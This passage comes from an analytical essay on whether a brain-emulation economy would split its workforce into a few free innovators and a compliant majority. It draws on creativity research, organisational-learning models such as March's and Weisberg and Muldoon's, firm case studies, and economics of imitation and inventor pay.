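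The table gives the numbers at four correlations, including those for the most creative one in a million. It assumes that both traits follow bell curves and that one correlation describes the whole population. The correlations are illustrative because nobody has measured the link between docility and innovation at this level.

| Correlation between creativity and docility | Docile people among the top 1 in 10,000 | Docile people among the top 1 in a million | Extra cost worth paying for the most creative person of any temperament |
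|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 800 | 20% of hardware |
| −0.1 | 37,000 | 300 | 33% |
| −0.2 | 14,000 | 80 | 51% |
| −0.5 | 74 | Probably none | 166% |

The last column allows for the fact that the most creative docile person is usually less creative than the most creative person overall. In a population of 8 billion, the most creative person should be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. The most creative person in the docile tenth should be about 6.0 above it if the traits are unrelated, and 5.5 at a correlation of −0.2. To turn that gap into output, treat creativity as the score on a person's record and suppose, as in one of the earlier examples, that half of the variation in log output belongs to the person and σ is 1. At −0.2 the gap is 0.82 standard deviations, so copies of the most creative person produce

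$$e^{0.5 \times 0.82} \approx 1.51$$

times as much as copies of the most creative docile person. If the docile copies cost nothing beyond their hardware, the employer should choose the less docile template as long as managing its copies adds less than 51 per cent to the hardware cost.

At the correlations the German survey suggests, tens of thousands of people would be both docile and extremely creative. At a correlation of −0.5, there would be few or none, and the employer would have to accept either less talent or less docility. That correlation seems too strong, because it would put the average docility of the 800,000 most creative people about two standard deviations below the mean, a far larger gap than those in Feist's studies above. However, those studies compared more and less creative scientists, who may all differ from the general population in the same direction, and none measured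 docility.

One compliant genius also can't cover every field. An employer might want separate templates for chemistry, software and medicine, and several in each so that the copies don't all have the same ideas. If it needs 200 templates from the top one in a million, it can find enough docile people if the correlation is −0.1, but not if it is −0.2. In the second case, it could loosen its standard of docility a little or take some difficult people. The split by temperament would then be a matter of degree, with perhaps a few dozen awkward templates among a hundred easy ones.

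### Whether the work itself requires refusal

If some innovations require a person to refuse instructions, no search will find a fully compliant person who can make them. Stories about innovators often suggest that such innovations exist. Shuji Nakamura, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physics for the blue light-emitting diode, says that his company's president ordered him to stop working on the material he was using, and that he ignored the order. But people rarely tell stories about engineers who ignored an order to stop and then failed.

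Reichensperger (2018), in *Three essays on inventors, inventions, and innovation*, asked a broader group, winners of the R&D 100 Awards, how their inventions had come about. A US magazine gives these awards each year to about a hundred new products that it considers technologically significant. The answers came from 415 winners between 2005 and 2014.

For 69 per cent of these inventors, the invention was the intended result of a research project. Another 7 per cent described it as an expected by-product, and 9 per cent said the idea came directly from their normal job and was then developed in a project. Only 10 per cent described it as an unexpected by-product, and 5 per cent said it came from a moment of inspiration outside their professional field. Most of these inventors didn't have to defy anyone to invent what they did.

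Reichensperger didn't ask who chose the target, so an inventor who spent two years persuading a manager to set up a project might give the same answer as one who was assigned to it. The award also goes only to products that are ready for sale or licensing, which probably excludes many ideas that managers rejected. Only 9 per cent of the inventors she approached replied.

Even so, her figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that all the unexpected by-products and moments of inspiration, 15 per cent of the total, depended on someone ignoring instructions. Compliant copies would then make 85 per cent as many inventions as independent ones. If an independent copy costs a fifth more than a compliant one, the same budget buys 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, as many of them, so the two arrangements produce almost the same number of inventions for the money, with compliance slightly ahead. However, the missing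 15 per cent might include the most important inventions. The 15 per cent figure might also be much too high, because a worker who notices an unexpected result doesn't have to disobey if they can report it and someone lets them pursue it.

A compliant innovator needs someone's permission to continue a cancelled project. Suppose managers cancel a hundred projects, two of which would have led to breakthroughs. A defiant innovator who secretly continues all of them rescues both, but also works on 98 failures. A compliant innovator could rescue the same two, more slowly, if the employer let everyone spend a day a week on any cancelled project they still believed in. Giving a compliant person this autonomy would be easier for the employer than putting up with a rebellious one.

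This works only if the compliant innovator still believes in the project. Someone who stops work when told to will go back to it on the free day if they still think the boss is wrong, but not if they decide the boss must be right. I expect many docile people would decide the boss is right, since the habit of deferring to a superior probably affects what people think as well as what they do. The employer needs someone who obeys orders but isn't persuaded by rank, and none of these studies measured those two traits separately.

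Some evidence suggests that creativity and disagreeableness go together. *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, a collection of excerpts by the writer Gwern, includes Helson's 1971 comparison of more and less creative women mathematicians with similar IQs. Observers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to rated the more creative ones as less conventional in their thinking and more "rebellious and non-conforming". But a woman who became a research mathematician at that time had to ignore a lot of people's advice, so rebelliousness may have been needed more for the career than for the mathematics.

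The same collection reports a study of 196 academic psychologists by Helmreich and colleagues. Those who enjoyed hard work and difficult tasks published more and were cited more, while those who liked competing with other people and beating them published more but were cited less. An employer interested in influential work would therefore do better with people who want to solve the problem than with people who want to win. Reichensperger's award winners also said they cared most about the satisfaction of solving technical problems, which they rated 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.4 for money. People may understate how much they care about money, but someone who enjoys an assigned problem has less reason to refuse it.

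Conti and colleagues found that experienced inventors had less of an advantage where firms controlled the research targets. This is a better argument for freedom than any of the personality studies. But an employer can also give freedom to a docile person, so the evidence for giving some innovators more freedom is stronger than the evidence for choosing people who are hard to manage.

### Finding them

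An employer has no list of the world's most creative people to check for docility, and personality tests would help only a little in finding them. Gwern's collection quotes Simonton on a creativity scale whose scores correlated at 0.31 with experts' ratings of 57 mathematicians. If test scores correlated equally well with real creative ability across all of humanity, only about one in 220 people in the top 0.01% on the test would also be in the top 0.01% for creativity.

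Combining several measures works better. Feist and Barron followed a group of men for 44 years. Observers' ratings of the men's intellect and potential at 27, together with two personality scores, explained a little more than a third of the variation in their creative achievement by 72. If a combined score predicted that well for everyone, about one in 24 of the people scoring in the top 1 in 10,000 would actually belong to the creative elite. The men's achievements must also have reflected luck and opportunity, so the measures may predict ability better than this suggests. But they may do worse when an employer uses them on people with very different lives.

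Docility should be much easier to test than the ability to make breakthroughs. People might fake it on a questionnaire, especially if they wanted to be copied a million times. But an employer could start a few hundred copies from one saved state, give each a different unwelcome order, and see how many obeyed. These tests might miss resistance that takes years to build up, but they would take only a few hours of each copy's time, while a test for breakthroughs could take thousands of years of work.

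The cheapest method would be to look for docile people among those with strong records. This would miss gentle people whose colleagues ignored their ideas, and docile people who spent their careers on somebody else's bad project. The employer might find their ideas in old suggestion schemes and rejected proposals, but someone would then have to work out which ones were good.

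## How a free minority's discoveries reach the compliant majority

A discovery is worth little to a firm until other workers use it. Two computer models, from 1991 and 2009, are the best-known theoretical support for having a few people explore while the rest adopt what they find, but they support it less than their summaries suggest.

### March's slow and fast learners

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation that learns from its members while they learn from it. In the model, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of the 50 members starts out equally likely to be right, wrong or without an opinion on each fact. The organisation's official procedures and doctrine, called its "code", start out neutral on every fact.

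Two things happen in each round. Where the code has an opinion that a person doesn't share, the person adopts it with probability *p*₁. The code, for its part, learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree with the code on some fact outnumber those who agree by *k*, the code switches to their view with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

With *p*₂ = 0.5 and a margin of three people, that is 87.5 per cent. Nobody in the model checks a belief against reality. Beliefs improve only because the code is updated to match the beliefs of people who happen to be better informed, and the rest then copy the code.

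Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code's, right or wrong, and learning stops. People who adopt the code's beliefs slowly delay this, which gives the code time to learn from them. A belief that contradicts the code lasts about 1.1 rounds on average in someone with *p*₁ = 0.9 and ten rounds in someone with *p*₁ = 0.1. March found that organisations ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly from the code.

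March then mixed slow learners (with a learning rate of 0.1) and fast ones (0.9). A group with half of each, for an average of 0.5, ended up better informed than a group in which everyone learned at 0.5. The same was true at other averages. As the group learned, the slow learners supplied most of the improvements and the fast learners got most of the benefit. People who can choose have no selfish reason to learn slowly, so March thought an organisation might struggle to get enough slow learners. An emulation employer could choose templates of both kinds.

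In the same model, an organisation with more slow learners always knew more in the end. A mix of fast and slow learners beats a uniform group with the same average learning speed, but a group made up entirely of slow learners does better still and only takes longer to settle. On this model, then, fast learners suit an employer who is in a hurry or has some other reason to want them, such as their lower cost.

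Fast learning isn't quite the same as compliance. March's fast learners change what they believe, whereas a compliant worker might follow the official method and still privately think it wrong. An organisation could learn from such a worker by asking. The loss in March's model occurs because people give up their different beliefs, so obedience causes it only if it also changes their minds.

Copying workers would distort how the code learns. If the only person better informed than the code disagrees with it, the code has a 50 per cent probability of switching to her view when *p*₂ = 0.5. If the employer starts nine more copies of her, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent, although the copies add no new evidence. A firm that learned from its workers this way would need to count a clan's shared opinion only once.

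March also let the facts change, each with a 2 per cent chance per round. An organisation with fixed membership eventually became no more accurate than guessing, because everyone agreed and the code could no longer learn from members who differed from it. Replacing about a tenth of the members each round with newcomers who had random beliefs kept the organisation's knowledge at a moderate level. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but a few of them were right where the code was wrong. Restarting workers from an old saved state would help much less than this kind of turnover, since all the newcomers would have the same beliefs, mostly taken from an earlier version of the code.

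### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models a research topic as a landscape on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach to the topic, meaning a particular question studied with particular instruments, methods and background theories. A square's height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid has two hills, and the rest is flat and worthless. Scientists start at random on the flat part and can see only the eight squares around their own.

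A *follower* moves to a neighbouring square that someone has already visited and that is higher than their own. If none of the visited squares is higher, the follower tries an unvisited one. A *maverick* prefers unvisited squares, and after a move downhill steps back and turns in a new direction. *Controls* climb hills and ignore other scientists.

Mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, in 80 rounds on average, while 200 followers found both in only 12 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had visited 17 per cent of the squares on the hills. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks, the combined group visited 28 per cent in half the time. With 100 followers, adding ten mavericks raised the figure from 7 to 15 per cent. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to explore. Since a maverick probably needs more resources,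 being unable to borrow other people's techniques and equipment, they thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, which is very close to the split workforce.

The paper's own figures cast doubt on the claim that mavericks stimulate followers. Ten mavericks working without followers visited 12 per cent of the hill squares in 500 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to a group of followers raised the group's total by 8 or 11 percentage points, so the mavericks' own visits could account for the whole gain.

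Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced the followers' poor results to a programming error. The program used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule used "greater than". A lone follower on flat ground would take one step, go back because the square it had just left was visited and equally high, and then move between those two squares for the rest of the run. The controls also had an error, which kept them still for 98 per cent of their time on flat ground.

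With both errors corrected, the followers gained nothing from mavericks. A hundred followers visited 23 per cent of the hill squares on their own, and 21 per cent when they shared the landscape with 50 mavericks. The controls, who ignore everyone, did best of the original three types.

| Type of scientist | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Hill squares visited by 10 scientists in 200 rounds | Hill squares visited by 100 scientists in 200 rounds |
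|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 79% | 7% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 75% | 8% | 37% |
| Controls | 100% | 19% | 67% |

Given this criticism, the model is no longer evidence for keeping a small free minority, but such a minority could still be useful. In a landscape with two smooth hills, anyone who finds a slope can climb it without help, so people have little need for each other's discoveries.

### When other people's discoveries help

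Alexander and colleagues also tried a harder problem. Each agent held a set of yes-or-no beliefs, and the value of each belief depended on some of the others, just as a faster conveyor belt helps only if the packers can keep up. In every round, an agent tried changing one belief and kept the change if its total score rose. In some runs, all the other agents then also adopted the change.

When the beliefs affected each other in random ways, adopting other agents' improvements made almost no difference. With 96 beliefs that each depended on 16 others, the average final score was 0.66 with or without adoption. In another version, where a belief scored higher the more it matched its neighbours, adopting other agents' improvements helped, mostly by saving time. With each belief depending on eight others, agents finished after about 250 rounds instead of nearly 1,000, with a slightly better score.

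A change that helped its discoverer can harm an agent whose other beliefs differ. Emulations partly avoid this problem. If 10,000 copies of one clerk do the same job with the same tools, an improvement that works for one will nearly always work for the rest. An improvement is less likely to carry over from a brilliant chemist to the clerks, or from clerks in a bank to clerks in a port. A free innovator who wants to improve the clerks' work should therefore test each idea on a copy of the clerk.

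Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected to Weisberg and Muldoon's rules rather than their program. The followers in their model spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which no sensible scientist would do when the results are already published. In Thoma's version, "explorers" move away from what others have done, while "extractors" look for unvisited squares close to the best discovery they can see.

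When these scientists could see and move only one square, all-explorer groups did best for most of the run. After 50 rounds, these groups had found 15 per cent of the total value, compared with 8 per cent for an even mix. But at ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best and all-explorer groups did worst. At a range of ten, extractors found more than four times as much value each as explorers did. Thoma suggests that extractors with a short range don't see the explorers' best work, or can't tell where it leads.

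Thoma's model is the best theoretical case for some kind of split, but her extractors are hardly a compliant majority, because they decide for themselves what to do next. They read widely, judge which discovery is the most promising, and find something new to do near it. A worker who applies a finished method to a thousand invoices does none of this, so a firm that relied on the model would need a large group of fairly independent developers between the explorers and the clerks.

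Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, asked whether a group needs a mix of conformists and independents. In their model, 40 agents search a landscape with two main peaks, and each agent heads toward another's position only if that position is good enough to meet its threshold. Some groups mixed conformists with more independent agents. In others, every agent had the same threshold, equal to the average of a mixed group. Both kinds of group did equally well. An employer could therefore make everybody moderately independent instead of giving a few people more independence than the rest.

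That result changed when agents could keep going after a step that made their results worse. On bumpy landscapes, where a small local rise can mislead people, this tolerance of failure greatly improved the performance of mixed, mostly conformist groups but did not help uniform ones. On smooth landscapes it made mixed groups perform worse. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, likewise found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problems were hard enough. Every agent in Sulik's model had the same tolerance of failure, so the results don't cover a firm that tolerates failure only in its free minority and punishes it in other workers.

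All these models, from March's onwards, give each person a fixed style. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) instead lets each individual weigh developing an existing theory against looking for a new one, and the community cycles between the two. A firm could imitate this by giving its compliant workers time to explore freely whenever the current methods stopped improving.

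### How small the minority can be

None of the models tests a minority as small as one in a thousand. March plots mixed groups with average learning rates from 0.2 to 0.8, so at least an eighth of the people were slow learners. The mixes that Thoma describes in most detail had 40 or 50 per cent explorers. Sulik and colleagues report the most encouraging figure for a small minority. In their most conformist mixed groups, only about one agent in 25 had a threshold above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one in 500 above 0.5. On bumpy landscapes, these groups gained the most from tolerance of failure.

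The effort needed to find a better method doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so a percentage of innovators may be the wrong thing to look for. For example, a free innovator might cost as much as 1.2 compliant workers and each year find improvements that save 0.1 per cent of the labour in one kind of job. She would pay for herself within a year if 1,200 workers did that job, and would save the labour of 1,000 workers a year if a million did.

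With a million users, another innovator would be worth adding even if she saved only a little over 0.0001 per cent. A large compliant majority therefore allows a tiny minority to cover its costs, but it also makes a bigger minority profitable. The number of innovators a firm needs depends more on how many kinds of job it has than on how many workers. A firm with 1,000 kinds of job that needs ten innovators for each must have 10,000 innovators, which is 0.1 per cent of a workforce of ten million but 10 per cent of a workforce of 100,000.

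### Separate units in real firms

Firms have tried to protect explorers by moving them out of the main business. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. Seven took place inside the existing departments, nine used teams drawn from several departments, and four used teams outside the organisation with little support from its management. The other 15 used separate units with their own staff, processes and culture, whose heads reported to the same senior executives as the existing business did.

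More than 90 per cent of the separate units with this link at the top achieved their goals. Only about a quarter of the attempts inside existing departments did, and none of the attempts by the other two kinds of team. The failure of the unsupported teams suggests that separation isn't enough and that someone senior has to be responsible for both sides. But there were only four unsupported teams, and if such teams succeeded half the time, all four would fail in one sample out of 16.

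Judging success by goals is also a weak test, since a firm that sets an easy goal will meet it. O'Reilly and Tushman did find that the existing businesses usually held steady or improved under the linked design. But executives chose the designs and may have given the separate units to projects they already believed in, which could explain some of the 90 per cent success rate.

Junni, Sarala and colleagues (2013) combined later studies in *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance*. They found that firms which both explored and exploited tended to perform better. The strength of the link depended on the industry and the measures used, and it was stronger when performance was measured by people's impressions. Their average covers every way of combining the two activities, including having the same employees do both, so it is only indirect evidence for separate units.

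There is better evidence that freedom helps the people who have it. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied 73 life scientists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder. The institute funds people rather than projects for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. The comparison group had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary government grants, which were shorter, tied to stated aims and hard to renew after a failure.

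After adjusting for earlier records, the study found that the Hughes scientists published about 40 per cent more papers than the others and nearly twice as many in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published about a third more flops, defined as papers cited less than any of their own earlier work. We would expect both increases if the Hughes scientists were taking bigger risks. However, the institute may have spotted promise that didn't show in the records, and its scientists also gained money and prestige.

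The Hughes scientists' influential papers spread because other researchers, who were free to ignore them, understood them, saw a use for them and changed their own projects. In a firm with a compliant majority, managers would have to do much of this for the workers. Two famous cases illustrate what can happen then. These cases may not be typical, because people remember these laboratories for their spectacular results and have forgotten most others.

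In 1943 a small group of Lockheed engineers under Kelly Johnson, working apart from the rest of the company, designed and built the prototype of the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. The group, which became known as the Skunk Works, had little paperwork and very close contact with its customer, the US military, which had asked for the aircraft. Lockheed's ordinary factories then built more than 1,700 P-80s. The factory workers didn't have to judge whether a jet fighter was worth building, because the military had already decided it was.

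Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, across the country from its headquarters. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Xerox never put it on general sale, and its expensive successor, the Star, sold poorly. Apple staff visited PARC in 1979, and Apple later made this kind of computer a success. Some of PARC's people also left to found rival companies.

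But Xerox did adopt PARC's laser printer. Michael Hiltzik's history of the centre, *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), reports that the printer alone repaid the company's investment in PARC many times over. It was built around a copier, so Xerox's factories could already make it and its sales staff knew who would want it. The computer required a new kind of customer and a new way of selling. In both companies, the inventions that spread were the ones the rest of the organisation was already equipped to use. An independent minority will presumably also make some discoveries that the majority isn't equipped to use.

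### Who decides what to adopt

Compliant workers should have the clear advantage of not obstructing a new method to protect themselves. Atkin and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, gave football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new way to cut material with less waste. Few firms adopted it. The firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new method slowed them down at first, so some cutters misled the owners about its value. When the researchers offered workers a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that the method worked, more firms adopted it.

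Docile cutters would probably have used the new method as soon as the owner told them to, but the owner would first have to know that it was worth using. Workers who wait for orders won't pick up a good idea from the next workshop, so they would adopt it quickly once the owner decided to use it and might never adopt it otherwise.

Compliant workers would adopt bad ideas as readily as good ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are improvements, and a manager approves 80 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad, a compliant workforce adopts 80 good changes and 180 bad ones. A more stubborn workforce might accept 70 per cent of the good approved changes and 30 per cent of the bad, which leaves 56 good and 54 bad. If the harm from a bad change equals the benefit from a good one, the stubborn workforce roughly breaks even while the compliant one ends up well behind.

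An emulation employer could screen ideas through trials that compare methods on copies of the same clerk, instead of relying on workers' resistance. If such trials approved 95 per cent of 100 good ideas and 2 per cent of 900 bad ones, the firm would adopt 95 improvements and 18 mistakes. Compliance makes these trials more reliable, because every copy follows the method it was given. The trials work less well for a new kind of product. Xerox, for example, could not have learned from trials on clerks in 1973 how many people would want a personal computer. They also work less well for a change whose harm takes years to appear.

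Someone has to judge the ideas that can't be tested quickly, and compliant managers may be poor judges if they tend to agree with whoever is senior. Free innovators understand the ideas better but favour their own. The executive with formal authority may in practice just accept what the best-informed innovator says. The problem doesn't arise in March's model, because he assumes the organisation can tell which members are better informed.

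Ordinary members of a group can also help judge a dissenter's idea. *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (De Dreu and West, 2001) reports surveys of two small samples of work teams. Teams in which a minority often disagreed with the majority produced more innovations, but only if members took a real part in decisions. De Dreu and West suggest that dissent makes people think more widely, and participation lets them turn those thoughts into something the team can use. The surveys can't rule out that innovative teams have more to argue about and decide.

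If the explanation is right, putting dissenters in a separate laboratory and sending orders to everyone else loses much of the benefit. An employer might get it back by including some of the compliant workers in decisions about their own jobs. Even docile workers may well say where a proposed method would fail if the boss sincerely asks for objections. But they may also come to share the boss's view, so the employer should ask them before anyone senior gives an opinion. This is easy to arrange with copies, because the employer can save the workers' state before announcing the proposal, then ask one set of copies to argue for it and another to argue against it.

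New methods are hardest to introduce where copies have been in the same job for a long time. Retraining 10,000 of them for 20 hours each takes 200,000 hours. Retraining one template and replacing the rest with copies of it takes 20 hours, but the firm loses everything the old copies had learned about their own customers and machines. This loss doesn't arise for tasks that last an hour. But a copy that has spent five years in one hospital may know things worth far more than 20 hours of training, so the employer would do better to retrain that copy.

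## Whether the split would last

A firm whose free innovators and compliant majority work well together still has to keep them that way. The innovators are expensive and often have nothing to show for a year's work, so cutting them is an easy way to save money. They may also decide they would do better elsewhere, or their colleagues may tire of them.

### Living off other firms' innovators

A firm that drops its innovators can still imitate rivals that kept theirs. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled what happens when everyone has this option, using an imaginary animal rather than firms. In his model, copying is an advantage while copiers are rare, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody copied.

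His model is easy to apply to firms. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year if it uses the right method and loses 100 if it uses the wrong one. A firm with its own innovators always finds the right method, but they cost 40 a year, which leaves 60. An imitator spends nothing on innovators and copies the method that a randomly chosen firm used the year before. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an upheaval, after which an old method is as likely to be wrong as right and so earns nothing on average.

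If almost every other firm innovates, the imitator's method is one year old and worth 90 on average. Once imitators are common, an imitator often copies a firm that copied another firm, and the method may be many years old. If a share *p* of firms imitate and the yearly chance of an upheaval is *u*, an imitator earns on average

$$100 \times \frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

An imitating firm earns 82 when half the firms imitate and 47 when nine in ten do. Firms will switch to imitation as long as it earns more than 60, and stop when five in six imitate. Every firm then earns 60, the same as if they had all kept their innovators.

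More generally, if innovators cost a fraction *c* of the gain from the right method and copying costs a fraction *s*, the share of imitators settles at

$$\hat{p} = 1-\frac{(1-c)\,u}{(1-u)(c-s)}$$

Secrecy makes copying more expensive and patents delay it. The table uses the same numbers as before and extends Rogers's model to cases where each act of copying takes several years.

| How hard it is to copy | Share of firms that imitate |
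|---|---|
| Free, takes one year | 83% |
| Takes one year and costs 20% of the gain | 67% |
| Takes one year and costs 30% of the gain | 33% |
| Free, takes three years | 44% |
| Free, takes five years | None |

Fairly modest obstacles therefore keep many more innovators employed, but the average firm still earns 60 in every row. To earn more, firms need a way to share the cost of innovation, such as a patent whose owner sells licences. Suppose one firm in ten innovates and sells the current method to the other nine for 10 each. The innovating firm earns 60 plus 90 in fees, and the others earn 90 each. The split is then between a few firms that specialise in discovery and many that employ almost only compliant workers. An economy could keep its free minority this way even if most employers had got rid of theirs.

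Rogers warned that his model leaves out several things that might make copying more useful. Its copiers don't look for successful individuals to copy, improve on what they copy, or choose between copying and learning based on the quality of the available information. Firms do all three. If an imitator can tell which firms innovate and copies only those, it earns 90 however many others do the same. Average profits rise well above 60, but every firm would rather leave innovation to others, so the economy may end up with very few innovators.

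It also helps if the same learner can both copy and learn for itself. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* found that such learners can raise the whole population's fitness, and *Model 18*, a tutorial on the evolution of social learning, presents another strategy that escapes the paradox. One possibility is to copy first and work things out only if the copied method fails. In the example, if every firm did this and could spot a failure at no cost, the copied method would be wrong in only 5 per cent of years (half of the upheavals), and firms would earn 100 − 0.05 × 40, or 98.

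Because storage is cheap, an emulation employer that drops its innovators need not lose them for good. It could store them and restart them when a copied method stopped working, which a human research department can't do after disbanding for 19 years. But the innovators would have missed everything that happened while they were stored, and nobody would have been looking for a better method while the old one still worked.

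Copying people also makes secrets harder to keep. A rival that steals an innovator's file gets everything she knows, including what she was planning to try next, rather than just one design. The rival could run her in private, and the owner might never find out. But a copy of an innovator can advise another firm without carrying its secrets away, if the firm deletes the copy afterwards. This would make it easier to lease innovators by the hour, and firms that lease them have less need for their own.

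### Judging innovators too soon

A firm may keep its innovators and still spoil their work by how it judges them. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) argue in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* that as universities and funders came to judge scientists by citations, researchers moved away from new ideas and towards small additions to popular ones.

One account divides the life of an idea into exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. Exploration takes a lot of work and attracts few citations, and most ideas never get past it. The breakthrough brings citations and prizes. Incremental work adds less and less, but it still collects plenty of citations because so many people are now working on the idea. A scientist who wants citations therefore does better to join work on an established idea than to explore a new one.

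One of their examples is the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. It became practical thanks to an enzyme from a bacterium that biologists had found in a Yellowstone hot spring in the 1960s. The paper on the bacterium and the 1976 paper on isolating the enzyme both attracted little attention. The gene-editing tool CRISPR was first used in mammalian cells about 25 years after biologists first noticed the unusual DNA sequences it is based on. A manager reviewing either project after five years would have seen little reason to continue.

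Bhattacharya and Packalen add that citation counts affect who becomes a scientist. Eccentrics who like to work away from the crowd have less reason to enter science, and people who fit in more easily gradually replace them. In an emulation economy, this replacement could happen overnight if employers ranked templates by citations or patents.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The examples are all ideas that worked out, so they don't show how many neglected ideas deserved neglect. Lee, Reinstein and McDowell (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise an outside review that found too little support for the paper's claims and asked for statistical tests and definitions of terms such as "exploration" and "breakthrough". People also disagree about whether there is a slowdown to explain. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes the dispute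 over a well-known finding that papers have become less disruptive. Critics attribute the finding to flaws in the data and the measure.

American academic tenure gives a better test, because it removes much of the pressure at a known date. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members from five years before tenure to five years after. Their publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory fields and fell in fields such as mathematics and sociology. The pattern was the same for people who got tenure six years after their doctorate and people who took fourteen, so the timing followed tenure rather than age.

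After tenure, the researchers' papers more often combined earlier work in unusual ways, which is how the study measured novelty. About two-thirds of the researchers took up at least one new topic. But fewer of their papers were hits (the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year), and their most cited paper tended to come before tenure. An employer who wanted hits might therefore reasonably keep workers under the kind of pressure that researchers face before tenure.

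Tripodi and colleagues point out that none of this establishes cause. Novelty rose gradually, without the sharp break at tenure that they saw in publication rates. Unusual work may also take longer to be cited. Differences between researchers' publication rates shrank as tenure approached and widened again afterwards. If pressure causes this, an employer who looks for stars by testing candidates under pressure will see less of the difference between them.

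Emulation would make long research projects much easier or much harder to fund, depending on whether they need physical experiments. Hanson thinks an emulation economy might double in size every month or so. If investors expected returns to match, a project that tied up their money for a year would have to pay back about 4,000 times what it cost. A project that consists only of thinking could avoid this delay. At a thousand times human speed, twenty years of thought takes about a week, during which the economy grows by roughly 18 per cent. But running minds faster doesn't make cells grow faster or large machines quicker to build, so employers would probably underfund research that depends on either.

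An employer could avoid punishing individual failures by judging a group of copies together. If each of 100 copies has a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and their chances are independent, the group has an 87 per cent chance of at least one, so the manager can tolerate 99 failures. But if the copies all have the same idea, the group's chance may be little higher than 2 per cent, and after a few years without a breakthrough the manager will be under the usual pressure to close the group down.

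### Pay, poaching and private information

Some innovators partly pay for their own freedom by accepting lower salaries. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Comparing salaries across people would be misleading, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose an able biologist can choose between 100,000 dollars in a job with no freedom to publish and 80,000 in a job with it, while a weaker biologist's only offer is 70,000 without it. If the able biologist takes the 80,000 dollar job, comparing the two biologists' salaries would suggest that freedom comes with higher pay, even though the able biologist gave up 20,000 dollars for it.

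Stern therefore compared several offers to the same person. The jobs that allowed more participation in science paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. Later papers usually cite the discount as about a quarter. But when Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked over a thousand doctoral students how much pay they would give up to be able to publish in an industrial job, the answers varied enormously, and many would give up little.

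A 25 per cent pay cut could cover the whole extra cost of managing a free innovator, but only if she earns enough to accept it. Most emulations in Hanson's economy earn little more than the cost of their hardware, so they couldn't take such a cut and keep running at the same speed. A top innovator whose clan faced little competition might be able to. Stern's biologists may also have accepted lower pay partly to build a reputation that would help them get their next job, which is worth nothing to a copy that can't change jobs.

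Employers hold on to talented people partly because they know more about them than outsiders do. Suppose each inventor is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200 to any firm, and only her current employer knows which. If a rival offers the average, 150, the employer will outbid it for the inventors worth 200 and let it hire those worth 100. The rival learns to offer only 100, so the employer can keep its best people for little more than that.

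A published patent should weaken this advantage, because everyone can read it. Yet Michlbauer and Zwick found that German inventors with an early success were less likely than others to leave voluntarily later. They suggest that the first employer may match outside offers, promote the inventor to lead a team, or stop her from using the patented idea elsewhere. Successful inventors' pay rose faster than other people's, by about the same margin whether they stayed or moved. This suggests that outside offers, or the threat of them, at least partly explain the faster pay growth.

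It isn't clear how much talented people gain by moving. In *The Complex Relationship between Value of Invention, Prolific Inventor Productivity and Mobility*, Latham, Le Bas and Volodin studied inventors from five countries with at least 15 US patents each and found that those who changed firms more often were more productive. They also cite Hoisl's finding that a move raises an inventor's output but more productive inventors move less. Both could be true if good inventors gain from moving and their employers work hard to prevent it.

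Recent bidding for AI researchers shows how high offers can go when outsiders can judge the work. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had led the development of an openly published AI model, turned down about 125 million dollars over four years from Meta, then accepted after the company roughly doubled its offer. Meta was paying for one person's working hours. The buyer of a template could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, so an exclusive right to copy someone like Deitke could sell for far more.

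But copying also weakens the bargaining position of nearly everyone else. A clan can't charge a premium larger than its advantage over the next best clan. If its copies produce 150 per unit of hardware and the runner-up's produce 140, an employer will pay at most 10 extra for them, however rare that level of talent was among humans. A rival employer could also hire one copy for a day and test it, and so learn much of what only the present employer had known. An employer who wanted to keep that advantage would refuse all such trials.

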